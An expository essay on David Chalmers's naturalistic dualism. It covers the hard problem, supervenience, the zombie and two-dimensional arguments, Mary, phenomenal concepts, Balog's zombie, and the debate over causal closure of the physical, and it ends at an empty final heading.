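# Naturalistic dualism: David Chalmers on consciousness, physics and causal closure

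## What naturalistic dualism claims

Naturalistic dualism is the position in the philosophy of mind that conscious experience is not physical but depends on physical processes, above all those in brains, through laws of nature. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers named the position and gave its fullest statement in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In the same book, he accepted that physical events have sufficient physical causes. But if experience is not physical, and physical causes are enough to produce everything a person does, it is hard to see what experience contributes. Most of the debate about the view concerns this difficulty.

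### Experience and the hard problem

Suppose someone strikes middle C on a piano. The string sets the air vibrating, the wave reaches a listener's ear, the ear analyses it into frequencies, and a signal travels to the auditory cortex. The cortex picks out certain features of the sound and categorises it, and eventually the listener reacts, perhaps by remarking that the piano needs tuning. Chalmers, who gives this example, thinks none of this is very hard to understand in principle. But the listener also hears the note, and it sounds a certain way to her. Why does the processing come with any experience at all, and why with this one rather than the sound of a trumpet or the look of something red?

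Philosophers often say, in a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous, that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The same test applies to mental states. Pain is a conscious state because being in pain feels like something to whoever has it. This is phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. The phrase separates experience from other things that people call consciousness, such as being awake or paying attention. It is not a strict definition, since Chalmers doubts that anything more basic is available to define experience by.

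The book relies on a distinction Chalmers had already drawn in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). The "easy" problems of consciousness concern a cognitive system's abilities to discriminate stimuli, integrate information, report its own states and control its behaviour. Each ability is a function, meaning a causal role in producing behaviour, and we explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it. These problems are only relatively easy, and Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with experience.

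Chalmers supports the distinction by comparing questions about genes with questions about experience. If a biologist has explained how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, someone who objects that she has not explained how DNA is a gene is making a conceptual mistake, because storing and transmitting that information is all there is to being a gene. But someone who asks why a listener experiences middle C, after a neuroscientist has explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information about the note, does not seem to be making the same mistake. Francis Crick and Christof Koch, for instance, had proposed that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because they might bind together separately processed information about one object, such as its shape and colour. Chalmers allowed that this might explain binding,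 but it would still leave open why binding should come with experience.

Some philosophers reject the distinction and hold that once science has explained the functions, nothing is left to explain, and that anyone who sees a further question is confused. Chalmers concedes that he cannot prove them wrong, and he describes a "Great Divide" between two sides that soon run out of arguments. His case is conditional to that extent, because he starts from the claim that experience needs its own explanation and works out what follows.

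### Supervenience

Chalmers uses the concept of supervenience to describe how tightly experience depends on the physical. B properties supervene on A properties if no two possible situations are exactly alike in their A properties but differ in their B properties. The strength of this dependence is determined by which situations count as possible.

Logical supervenience covers every situation that one can coherently conceive, whatever the laws of nature. A flying telephone is possible in this sense, but a male vixen is not. Biological properties supervene logically on physical ones. If our world contains a living kangaroo, one cannot coherently conceive of a world that matches ours particle for particle but lacks that living kangaroo. Chalmers borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God, having settled all the physical facts, had nothing more to do to settle the biological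 ones.

Natural supervenience takes in only those situations that our laws of nature allow. The standard illustration is one mole of an ideal gas, which obeys

pV = KT,

where p is pressure, V volume, T temperature and K a constant. In nature, two moles of gas at the same temperature and volume always have the same pressure, KT/V. But a world with a larger K is perfectly conceivable, and there the same temperature and volume would go with a higher pressure. So pressure supervenes naturally, but not logically, on temperature and volume. In Kripke's image, God still had a law to lay down.

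The gas example works only because it starts from so few facts, the gas's temperature and volume. Chalmers counts the basic laws of physics among the physical facts, so the pressure of a gas does follow from all the physical facts together. He thinks that nearly everything above the level of basic physics also follows from them, and that experience is the exception. In his view, experience depends on the physical facts only through a law of nature, as pressure depends on temperature and volume.

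This lets him give an exact definition of physicalism, the view that everything is physical or necessitated by the physical. Physicalism is true if and only if every positive fact about our world also holds in every logically possible world that is physically indiscernible from ours. A positive fact is one that would remain true whatever was added to the world. The definition is limited to positive facts because we can conceive of a physical copy of our world with some non-physical angels added. It would be false in that copy that there are no angels, but this should not count against physicalism in our world. On this definition, a single physically indiscernible world in which one person's actual headache is missing would refute physicalism.

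### Psychophysical laws, and the difference from Descartes

A psychophysical law is a proposed law of nature that links physical states with experiences and is basic, meaning that it can't be derived from the laws of physics. In the piano case, such laws together with a full description of the listener's brain would imply that she hears that tone. Nobody has yet found such a law. Chalmers expected the laws to be simple, as fundamental laws in physics tend to be. He left open whether they would refer to experience itself or to more primitive "protophenomenal" properties that make up experience.

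Chalmers's precedent is nineteenth-century electromagnetism. Physicists tried and failed to explain electrical and magnetic phenomena with the mechanical principles they already had. They then accepted charge and electromagnetic forces as fundamental, and James Clerk Maxwell introduced new basic laws. The precedent shows that adding to the list of fundamental things can be good science, but the parallel is only partial. Physicists needed charge because it affects how bodies move. Psychophysical laws, as Chalmers conceives them, do not affect how bodies move, and the only evidence for them is that people have experiences.

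An old complaint against dualism is that nobody can explain how the physical and the non-physical connect. Dualists reply that basic laws never come with a connecting mechanism. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives the example of Newtonian gravitation, in which bodies attract one another according to a law, and Newton's theory contains no further link between them. This seems a fair answer to that complaint, although it leaves the dualist with more unexplained laws than the physicalist.

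René Descartes held that mind and body are two substances, or separate things, and that the mind acts on the body. Naturalistic dualism rejects both claims. It is a property dualism, which holds that one thing, the listener or her brain, has both physical properties and experiential properties that the physical ones do not entail. It also holds that the experiential properties do not interfere with the course of physical events. These two differences from Descartes are independent. As Chalmers points out, a property dualist can hold that experience acts on the brain, and a believer in two substances can deny it. Chalmers therefore disagrees with Descartes about interaction because he accepts the causal closure of the physical, not because he chooses properties over substances.

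The philosopher Brie Gertler, in *Dualism*, distinguishes two senses in which the view is naturalistic. In the first, consciousness is part of the natural world. It presumably evolved, and laws of nature govern its relation to the physical. In the second, consciousness should be investigated in a broadly scientific way, by collecting and systematising empirical data, though some of that data comes from introspection. A researcher can tell from a brain scan that a subject feels a tickle only because someone earlier reported a tickle while showing that kind of brain activity. Gertler notes that dualists think science will always need such reports, while most physicalists think it could in principle eventually do without them.

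Naturalistic dualism could be called a form of physicalism if whatever is fundamental and lawful is physical by definition. Chalmers grants that experience counts as physical if "physics" just means the science of what is fundamental. He prefers a narrower usage because physicists never need to posit experience to account for the external world, and he thinks the choice of word matters little.

### The four premises

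The argument for the position, as Chalmers summarised it in 1996, has four premises:

1. There is conscious experience.
2. Experience does not supervene logically on the physical.
3. If something does not supervene logically on the physical facts, physicalism is false.
4. The physical world is causally closed: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

The first three premises imply that physicalism is false. Premise 2 rests largely on the conceivability of zombies, imagined beings physically identical to conscious people but without experience. Premise 3 follows from the definition of physicalism given above, so anyone who rejects it has to argue that the definition is wrong.

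Chalmers moves from the falsity of physicalism to naturalistic dualism by adding premise 4 and the assumption that physically identical beings in our world have identical experiences. He mentions this assumption only briefly, but if it holds as a matter of law rather than luck, it is natural supervenience, which means that two situations allowed by our laws of nature cannot differ in experience without differing physically. By premise 2, this dependence is not logical. Experience therefore arises from the physical by laws of nature and is not itself physical.

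Experience could supervene naturally on the brain and still affect neurons if the laws connecting them ran in both directions. Premise 4, causal closure, rules this out and leaves only laws that run from the physical to the experiential.

Nobody has two physically identical people to compare, so the support for the further assumption is indirect. Experience varies systematically with the state of the brain in all the familiar cases. Illusions and hallucinations suggest that a person's surroundings affect her experience only through their effect on her internal state. The assumption is therefore reasonable, but it is still an extrapolation from observed cases, and the arguments against physicalism do not help establish it.

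### What the view says about interaction

If the listener says "That was middle C," closure implies that the movements of her tongue and larynx have sufficient physical causes, which run back through her motor and auditory cortex to the piano string. One could in principle explain the whole utterance without mentioning how the note sounded to her, and nothing in the explanation would imply that it sounded like anything. Chalmers accepts the thesis of explanatory irrelevance, that the same is true of all behaviour, including what people say about their own experiences.

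Chalmers leaves open whether experience causes anything. He thinks the answer depends on what causation is, which philosophers do not understand well enough to settle the matter. Perhaps an event can have two sufficient causes, one physical and one experiential. Or experience may belong to the inner nature of the things that do the physical causing, the option that attracted him most. On either account, experience could be a cause even though a physical explanation can leave it out.

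Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical states cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical. Critics often call naturalistic dualism epiphenomenalist, but Chalmers declined the label: "I do not describe my view as epiphenomenalism." He did say that the view is epiphenomenalist "to a first approximation", that it implies at least a weak form of the doctrine, and that it might imply a stronger one. He would accept the stronger form if so, because he found it counterintuitive but thought the alternatives were wrong. Experience is therefore non-interacting on the 1996 view in the sense that physical processes have no gaps for it to fill, but Chalmers did not declare it causally inert. By 2002 he had also become less confident that the physical world is causally closed, and he gave some credence to interactionism.

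### The rival positions and their support

Denying any one of the four premises leads to a different position:

- **Premise 1:** eliminativism, on which nobody has phenomenal experience.
- **Premise 2:** reductive physicalism, usually in the form of functionalism, on which being conscious just is having states that play a certain causal role.
- **Premise 3:** non-reductive physicalism, on which no reasoning leads from the physical facts to the facts about experience, although the first necessitate the second.
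- **Premise 4:** interactionism, on which non-physical experience also affects physical events.

Russellian monism holds that experience or its ingredients are the inner nature of what physics describes only through relations. It does not fit the scheme neatly, because whether it accepts premise 2 depends on whether "physical" covers that inner nature. Chalmers treated it as a variant of his own position in his 1996 book and gave it a class of its own in his 2002 paper. "Type C" referred to dualists in the book but to a group of physicalists in the paper, so descriptive names are safer. The book also lists "don't-have-a-clue materialism", whose adherents find consciousness utterly mysterious but are sure that it must be physical. Chalmers remarks that many people hold this view but few defend it in print.

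The best figures on how philosophers' views divide come from a survey that Bourget and Chalmers ran in late 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). PhilPapers, the online index behind the survey, lists it as its most recent. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers who work or publish in English, and 1,785 completed the survey. The percentages combine those who accept a view with those who lean toward it.

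| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16.4%, conceivable but not possible 36.5%, metaphysically possible 24.4%, other 22.5% |

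Only about a thousand people answered each of the two middle questions, and many of them had volunteered for extra questions. Bourget and Chalmers warn against treating the raw results as representative of the profession. When they counted only people whose compulsory set included the question, and reweighted for gender and specialisation, support for dualism fell from 19.4% to 15.1%. Both figures are lower than the one in the table because they include people who skipped the question. Support for the hard problem hardly changed. The survey also had no option for naturalistic dualism, so the dualists may include interactionists and believers in souls.

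Dualism is a minority view, but philosophers who accept a hard problem, the starting point of Chalmers's argument, outnumber those who reject it by about two to one. This is close to the ratio of two or three to one that Chalmers reported from informal polls in 1996. Physicalists are also in the majority, so many of them probably accept that there is a hard problem. They seem to combine the two views by holding that zombies are conceivable but not possible. This is the most common answer on zombies and the one non-reductive physicalists give, and it amounts to rejecting premise 3.

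## Why Chalmers holds that consciousness is not physical

Chalmers's case against physicalism starts from what we can conceive, which many philosophers distrust as a guide to what the world is like. In 1996 he argued that experience does not supervene logically on the physical, and that physicalism is therefore false. He later set out the same reasoning in smaller steps in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, which makes it easier to see where different physicalists disagree with him.

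### The conceivability argument

Let P be the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about the universe, covering every fundamental property of every particle. Let Q be some truth about experience, for instance that middle C sounds a certain way to the listener at the piano. The argument is then:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
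4. So physicalism is false.

Zombies are the usual example. The listener's zombie twin matches her molecule for molecule and also says that the piano needs tuning, but the note does not sound like anything to it. Few people think zombies exist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and Chalmers thinks that our laws of nature probably rule them out. The argument needs them only to be possible under other laws. It would work even without zombies if a physical duplicate of the listener could, for a moment, see a slightly different shade than she does at one point in the background of her visual field.

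The inference from possibility to the falsity of physicalism follows from the definition of physicalism, provided that Q is a positive truth, and few physicalists dispute it. The disagreement is over the first two steps. The first restates the claim that experience does not supervene logically on the physical, and non-reductive physicalists deny the second.

Chalmers's argument relies on ideal conceivability. A hypothesis is ideally conceivable if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. This is a stricter standard than nobody having noticed a contradiction. Someone who has not seen the proof of a difficult theorem may find its negation conceivable in the looser sense, although the negation is impossible. On a stronger version of ideal conceivability, one must also be able to imagine coherently a situation in which the hypothesis is true. Chalmers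 needs to claim only that conceivability in this stronger sense implies possibility. He thereby avoids some possible counterexamples from mathematics, where there may be truths that no reasoning could establish. We could never rule out their negations a priori, but we cannot clearly imagine the negations being true either.

### Water and H2O

The best-known difficulty for the step from conceivability to possibility comes from Kripke. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because reasoning alone could not have ruled out its being something else. But Kripke argued that if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. "Water is not H2O" therefore seems conceivable but impossible. If pain is related to some brain state as water is to H2O, zombies might also be conceivable but impossible.

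To answer this, Chalmers considers what a person imagines when she conceives that water is not H2O. She might imagine a world in which the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes is some other compound, XYZ. There is little reason to doubt that such a world is possible, but it can be described in two ways.

We can consider the XYZ world as actual by supposing that the liquid in our own oceans has been XYZ all along. If chemists discovered this, we should conclude that water is XYZ. We can also consider the XYZ world as counterfactual by holding fixed that our water is H2O and asking what would have been the case if XYZ had filled the oceans instead. On Kripke's view, the oceans would then have contained a liquid that resembled water but was not water.

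Two-dimensional semantics captures this by giving each term two intensions, which are functions from possible worlds to what the term picks out there. The primary intension applies to worlds considered as actual, and for "water" it picks out, roughly, the watery liquid in the speaker's surroundings. The secondary intension applies to worlds considered as counterfactual, and for "water" it picks out H2O in every world. Sentences also have two intensions, which are functions from worlds to truth values.

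| | Our world | The XYZ world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Water", primary intension | H2O | XYZ |
| "Water", secondary intension | H2O | H2O, if there is any |
| "Water is not H2O", primary intension | False | True |
| "Water is not H2O", secondary intension | False | False |

So someone who conceives that water is not H2O has in mind a possible world where the primary intension of "water is not H2O" is true. Chalmers finds the same pattern in Kripke's other examples. Someone who conceives that heat is not the motion of molecules, for instance, is conceiving of a world where something else causes sensations of heat. He therefore proposes a principle that all these examples satisfy: if a statement is ideally conceivable, its primary intension is true at some possible world.

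Applied to zombies, the principle implies that there is a possible world at which "P and not Q" is true on the primary reading. This does not yet refute physicalism, because physicalism is a claim about what the physical facts of our world necessitate, and that depends on secondary intensions. Chalmers still has to show that the difference between the two readings does not matter here.

This is fairly easy to argue for Q, whose primary and secondary intensions plausibly coincide. A liquid can look and taste like water without being water, but whatever feels like pain is pain, as Kripke had already argued. The primary intension of Q therefore can't pick out something that merely resembles consciousness.

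P is harder because its two intensions may differ. The primary intension of "mass" plausibly picks out whatever property resists acceleration and makes bodies attract one another in the right way. Its secondary intension may pick out only the particular property that does this in our world. P's primary intension could then be true at a world where another property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", plays the role of mass. That world would match ours in the structure of its physics but not in the intrinsic nature of the things with that structure. If experience is missing there because of this difference, then experience in our world depends on the intrinsic nature of matter, as Russellian monists hold.

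Chalmers accepts that he cannot close this gap, so he concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. He grants that Russellian monism is arguably a form of physicalism, though one that many physicalists would reject. The argument can therefore establish at most that the structure physics describes does not necessitate experience.

### Structure and dynamics

Nobody could actually think through P, so Chalmers needs a general reason to believe that zombies would remain conceivable on ideal reflection. Chalmers offers one based on the kind of description that physics gives:

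1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. Reasoning from such descriptions yields only more facts of the same kind.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.

A microphysical description specifies how particles, fields and waves are distributed in space and time, along with properties such as mass, charge and quantum state. Physicists define these properties by mathematical spaces of possible states and by the effects that the states have on one another. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics, but not a different kind of description. Chemistry emerges from physics and biology from chemistry, sometimes in surprising ways, but what one can deduce always concerns how larger things are arranged and behave.

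The third claim is the most contentious. A physicalist could point out that experience has structure too, since orange looks more like red than like green. Chalmers replies that these are similarities between specific ways of appearing, and that we can conceive of any spatial or formal structure without them. This reply again relies on what we can conceive, so the argument does not give wholly independent support to the claim that zombies are conceivable.

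Chalmers's argument challenges physicalists who expect future science to close the gap between physical processes and experience. Nagel, for example, suggested that we may be in the position of the pre-Socratic philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. But if Chalmers is right about physical description, a new theory of the familiar kind would let us deduce experience only if our concept of experience were already a concept of structure or function. Someone who hopes for such a theory therefore has to defend that view of the concept now. The alternatives are to expect physics to include consciousness itself or the intrinsic nature of matter, and Chalmers does not count either as ordinary physicalism.

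### Mary

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument (1982) concerns a neuroscientist, Mary, who knows everything about the physical processes involved in colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. The British philosopher C. D. Broad had argued similarly in 1925 that a "mathematical archangel" could not deduce the smell of ammonia from knowledge of its atoms. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who studied the physiology of colour vision but could not see colour himself, was an approximate real-life Mary.

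Chalmers thinks that the simple version of the argument fails. Mary knows all the facts of microphysics and neuroscience, but a physicalist can say that facts about experience are physical in a broader sense, because the facts she knows necessitate them. More importantly, Mary is also a perfect reasoner and still cannot deduce what red looks like. Refuting physicalism requires the further premise that physical facts necessitate only what a perfect reasoner could deduce from them, which is very close to the step from conceivability to possibility. The Mary case therefore mainly supports the first step of the conceivability argument, by showing that no reasoning leads from P to Q.

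A physicalist could still reply that Mary may fail only because she cannot acquire the concept of red experience in her room, and that she could make the deduction if she had it. Chalmers suggests in response that even after her release, when she has the concept, she could not always deduce what other people experience from their physical states.

Other physicalists deny that Mary learns a new fact. Some say that she only gains an ability, such as recognising red by sight. Others say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way, as Lois Lane does when she already knows that Superman can fly and then discovers that Clark Kent can. But Chalmers points out that Lois also learns a new fact, that someone who works for the *Daily Planet* can fly. He thinks that gaining new knowledge of this sort always involves learning some new fact, except in special cases such as learning what time it is.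 Jackson later became a physicalist, and the collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* includes his reply to his own argument.

### The reply that zombies are inconceivable

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the first step of the conceivability argument, and titled his 1995 paper on zombies *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*. As *Could Daniel Dennett be a zombie?*, a critical response to his book *Sweet Dreams* (2005), reconstructs his reasoning, Dennett thinks it makes no sense to call a being unconscious if no behavioural or objective test could distinguish it from a conscious person. A zombie would pass every such test by definition, so on his view the idea is contradictory.

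This reasoning works if being conscious is just having what such tests detect. Dualists deny that, so Dennett needs a separate argument for it. One he has offered is an analogy with life. A vitalist might insist that, after biologists had explained growth, metabolism and reproduction, they would still have to explain life itself. We would call him confused, and Dennett thinks people who believe in a hard problem of consciousness are confused in the same way.

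Chalmers replies that vitalists had a different worry, which was whether physical mechanisms could perform the biological functions. Once biologists found the mechanisms, vitalists no longer had reason for this doubt. Very few of them thought that life was something more than the functions. Broad, himself a vitalist, held that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, but he did not think the same of consciousness.

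The reply undermines the analogy, but it does not show that zombies are conceivable. Chalmers thinks the dispute at this point usually comes down to intuition, which fits his remarks about a "Great Divide". Most philosophers seem to share his intuition, since far more respondents to the 2020 survey thought zombies conceivable than inconceivable. This is some evidence that the idea has no obvious contradiction, though it may have a hidden one.

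### The reply that zombies are conceivable but impossible

The more popular reply is to accept the first step and deny the second. On this view, "if P, then Q" is a necessary truth, but nobody could establish it by reasoning alone.

The comparison with water supports this view less than it seems to. When someone conceives that water is not H2O, some possible world fits what she has in mind. But a physicalist who takes this line has to say that no possible world fits what we have in mind when we conceive of zombies. Chalmers calls the kind of necessity that would rule out such a world a "strong necessity" and argues that there are no clear examples of it elsewhere.

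Another difference is that someone who knew P could work out that water is H2O, because P settles which substance fills the oceans and behaves as water does, but could not work out that pain is a certain brain state. The physicalist therefore has to accept the identity of pain and the brain state as a basic principle. Chalmers argues that the only other principles this basic are fundamental laws of nature, which connect distinct properties. By that standard we should treat the link between pain and the brain state as a law too, as naturalistic dualists do.

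Philosophers have proposed many examples of strong necessities. Some theists, for instance, believe that God exists necessarily although reasoning alone cannot prove it. Chalmers rejects this view but adds that it would not help physicalists even if it were true. The physical truths would then necessitate God's existence, but God would still not be physical.

A more troubling objection uses Chalmers's principle against him. It seems conceivable that physicalism is true, and hence that P necessitates Q. By the principle, it is then possible that P necessitates Q. But in the standard logic of necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so P does necessitate Q and zombies are impossible. The principle therefore seems to support either side, depending on which hypothesis one conceives first.

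Chalmers replies that the truth of physicalism may seem conceivable at first but is not conceivable on ideal reflection. He holds this partly because he thinks the principle linking conceivability to possibility is itself a priori, which a critic of the principle will not accept. He still counts puzzles of this type among the most serious challenges to the principle, because independent reasoning does not clearly settle them. The zombie argument is therefore only as strong as the positive case for the principle.

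Chalmers argues that we need only one set of possible worlds, the coherently conceivable ones. Philosophers use possible worlds to explain what people mean, how they reason and what would have happened if things had gone differently. He argues that the conceivable worlds are enough for all of this, so we don't need a narrower set of "really" possible worlds. If there were such a set, it would also be unclear why conceiving something should ever be a guide to what it contained.

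According to *The two-dimensional argument against materialism and its semantic premise*, the most influential criticism is that the principle depends on an unjustified assumption about meaning. The assumption is that a necessary truth can be a posteriori (knowable only through empirical evidence) only if one of its concepts picks out its object through a contingent feature. The concept of water, for example, picks out H2O through its look, taste and location. If a concept of experience could pick out a brain state without such a feature, the assumption would be false.

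### Phenomenal concepts

Many physicalists think that our concepts of experience do work in some such special way. On this approach, the phenomenal concept strategy, the gap between P and Q comes from how we think about experience and not from experience itself. The strategy has several versions:

- **Recognitional concepts:** Brian Loar compares concepts of experience with a person's ability to recognise a certain kind of cactus as "one of those". She may not realise that a botanist's description fits the same plant.
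- **Quotational concepts:** David Papineau suggests that a concept of an experience contains the experience, much as quotation marks contain a word.
- **Indexical concepts:** John Perry compares concepts of experience with "now". Someone could know every objective fact about the world and still not know what time it is.

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) objects to comparing Mary's ignorance with ignorance of the time, because ignorance of the time disappears from an outside point of view. A later historian who knew all the physical facts would not wonder what time it had been, but she could still wonder what it was like for Mary to see red.

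In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet say that all versions of the strategy treat concepts of experience as isolated, with no a priori connections to physical or functional concepts. So however much physical information a person has, she can still think that all of it might be true and this feeling absent. Zombies would be conceivable, and Mary would have something to learn, even if experiences were brain states.

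Chalmers has a general argument against physicalists who explain the apparent gap between the brain and experience by some special psychological feature of our concepts. He asks whether we can conceive of zombies without that feature. If we can, the physical facts do not fully explain the feature, and the physicalist has a new gap between the brain and our concepts of experience. If we cannot, zombies have the feature too. But zombies do not share what Chalmers calls our epistemic situation, because some of their beliefs differ from ours in truth or justification. When Mary's zombie twin leaves the room, she becomes able to classify red things by sight and to think "I am in this state now", but she does not learn what it is like to see red, because for her it is not like anything. A feature that Mary and her twin share cannot explain why only Mary gains this knowledge.

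Carruthers and Veillet deny that zombies are in a different epistemic situation from ours. On Chalmers's own account, two people's corresponding beliefs can have the same truth value without being about the same thing. A person here believes truly that water is refreshing, and her twin in a world with XYZ in place of water has a corresponding true belief about XYZ. If zombies share our epistemic situation in this sense, then a zombie that calls itself "conscious" has a true belief about some state that it does have.

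Chalmers anticipated this move. He allows that we may be able to conceive of a being with some substitute for consciousness that it knows as well as we know our experiences. But he says that when we conceive of a zombie, we conceive of a being with no such substitute. Murillo-Lara raises a different problem, that zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If a being must have all our psychological attributes to share our epistemic situation, the argument cannot use zombies in the way it does.

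Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it does not refute physicalism, as he says. A physicalist can still accept as basic that experiences are identical to brain states, and would lose only one way of defending that choice.

### Balog's zombie

In *Conceivability, possibility, and the mind-body problem*, the philosopher Katalin Balog (1999) imagines a zombie that follows Chalmers's argument and concludes that physicalism is false. Physicalism is true in the zombie's world, so its argument must have a false premise. Balog contends that if Chalmers's premises are true, then so are the zombie's, which would mean that Chalmers's argument has a false premise too. She thinks the fault lies in the step from conceivability to possibility.

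Chalmers answers that the two arguments differ in a usually unstated premise, that someone is conscious, which is true when he says it and false when the zombie says it. To support this, he imagines a debate in the zombie world between a realist, who says that they are conscious in a sense that no functional analysis captures, and an eliminativist, who denies it. It seems plausible that the eliminativist would be right in that world.

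On Balog's view, by contrast, the zombie's word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so the zombie says something true when it calls itself conscious. To make this plausible, she describes "Yogis", conscious people who can refer directly to brain states that have no feeling associated with them. Chalmers replies that a Yogi who entered such a state for the first time would learn only something trivial, roughly that this sort of brain state is this sort of brain state, whereas Mary learns something substantial.

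The disagreement depends on what determines what a zombie's words mean. If a word refers to whatever state normally causes people to use it, then Balog seems to be right, because the zombie has brain states that cause it to say "conscious". Chalmers thinks that consciousness itself helps to determine what we mean by the word. His position is coherent, but it commits him to the possibility of beings who say everything we say about consciousness and are mistaken. He therefore needs to explain how we know we are not like them.

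### Why the argument does not settle what experience causes

Perry has suggested that people find zombies conceivable only because they already assume that consciousness has no effects. Chalmers points out that many people who reject this assumption still find zombies conceivable, including physicalists who think that consciousness is a brain process with ordinary physical effects.

Interactionists, who hold that non-physical experiences affect the physical world, can accept every step of the conceivability argument. Suppose that a listener's experience of middle C is non-physical and helps to move her tongue when she names the note. One can still conceive of a world with exactly the same physical events but no experience. Some of the movements in that world would lack a sufficient cause or would have a different one, but neither idea is contradictory. To rule out interactionism, Chalmers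 needs the further premise that the physical world is causally closed.

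## What causal closure says and how good the evidence is

Most subjects that scientists study are not causally closed. A meteorite, which is not biological, helped kill off the dinosaurs, and a thumbtack, which is not mental, can cause pain. Physics seems to be different. When an arm muscle contracts, the immediate cause is electrochemical activity in the nerves, which comes from activity in the motor cortex, and one never seems to need a cause from outside physics. The philosopher David Papineau uses examples like these in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (2005). He holds that closure, if true, is something scientists discovered and nobody could have known by reasoning alone.

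### Three versions of the thesis

Philosophers use the name "causal closure" for claims of different strength:

- Sufficiency: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- Fixed chances: physical causes fix the chances of every physical event.
- Exclusivity: no physical event has a non-physical cause.

Chalmers's argument uses sufficiency as its premise, but sufficiency is too weak as it stands. Suppose that the state of the listener's auditory cortex causes her experience of middle C, that the experience causes her to say "That was middle C", and that neither step could have failed. The state of her cortex is then a sufficient physical cause of what she says, even though it causes her to say it only through the experience. Papineau rules out this case by requiring an immediate cause, one that does not act through a non-physical intermediary.

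He also limits sufficiency to events that have a sufficient cause of some kind, because quantum mechanics implies that some events have none. This opens another loophole. Suppose a neuron has a 30% chance of firing given all the physical conditions, and an experience raises that chance to 40%. This is compatible with sufficiency, because nothing is sufficient to make the neuron fire. Papineau includes fixed chances in closure to rule out such cases.

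An effect with a sufficient physical cause could also have a redundant non-physical one. In Papineau's example, a man dies when a bullet and a bolt of lightning strike him at the same moment, and either alone would have killed him. Similarly, the listener's brain state and her experience might each be enough to make her speak. Her utterance would then have a sufficient, immediate physical cause, and physical causes would fix its chances, but it would also have a non-physical cause, which exclusivity forbids. Papineau finds it hard to believe that such double causation happens routinely.

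Chalmers needs a version of causal closure in which physical events have sufficient immediate physical causes, together with the claim that physical causes fix the chances of events. His thesis that consciousness is explanatorily irrelevant to behaviour requires the physical causes of behaviour to be sufficient. He does not need exclusivity, the claim that they are the only causes, which would rule out the double causation he left open in 1996.

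The word "closure" can also mislead, because causal closure restricts only what can affect the physical, not what the physical can affect. The even numbers are closed under addition because adding two of them always gives another even number, but causal closure allows physical causes to have non-physical effects. As Montero observes in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, a punch in the gut could cause pain in a non-physical soul without violating closure. Closure is therefore compatible with Chalmers's psychophysical laws.

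In *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, Lowe argues that some interactionist dualists can accept even the strongest plausible closure principle. If he is right, an argument from closure refutes these dualists only if it uses a principle that goes beyond the evidence.

"Physical" also needs a definition. If it covers only what current physicists recognise, closure is probably false, since physicists are likely to discover new fundamental causes. If it covers whatever a finished physics would recognise, nobody yet knows what closure means. Papineau credits this dilemma to Carl Hempel and avoids it by defining the physical as whatever is not essentially mental or biological. On this definition, closure is the claim that physical effects have sufficient causes that one can identify without using mental or biological categories. Chalmers and interactionists disagree about this claim, which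 could hold even if physicists discover new fundamental causes. Papineau also offers narrower definitions, such as equating the physical with the microscopic, which is close to Chalmers's 2002 wording that every microphysical state has a sufficient microphysical cause.

### How scientists came to accept closure

Whether the conservation laws of physics imply closure depends on what those laws are, as Papineau's history shows. Descartes held that the total "amount of motion", which he measured as mass times speed, stays constant. Speed has no direction, so a mind could change the direction of a particle in the brain without changing the total. Leibniz noticed this, and also that Descartes's law was wrong. He replaced it with the conservation of momentum, which takes direction into account, and of kinetic energy. In Leibniz's physics, particles change their motion only through collisions, and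 earlier physical states completely determine later ones, so the physical world is closed. He thought that mind and body never interact and that God arranged for them to stay coordinated, rather than concluding that the mind is physical.

Newton's physics reopened the question because it allowed forces that act without contact, such as gravity, and set no limit on how many kinds there are. He and his followers came to recognise magnetic and chemical forces, and also vital and mental forces that arise only in living or sentient things. By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had concluded that all forces conserve the sum of kinetic and potential energy. This didn't rule out mental forces, but it meant that they would have to obey a strict law and store whatever energy they took from moving particles, as gravity does when it slows two bodies that are moving apart.

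On Papineau's account, mainly physiology and molecular biology turned scientists against the idea of forces beyond those of ordinary physics and chemistry. As researchers learned how nerves, muscles and cells work, they found no sign of such forces. According to *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a short discussion of an earlier paper of his, he thinks the evidence became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century, when physicalism also became dominant in philosophy. The history in that paper is brief and in places openly speculative.

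Papineau tells this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly to answer the charge that naturalism rests on an unargued commitment. His answer is good but limited. Well-informed scientists once rejected closure and later changed their minds in response to evidence, but the evidence is that nobody found any mental forces. This counts against such forces only to the extent that physiologists would have noticed them if they existed.

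### Why energy conservation does not establish closure

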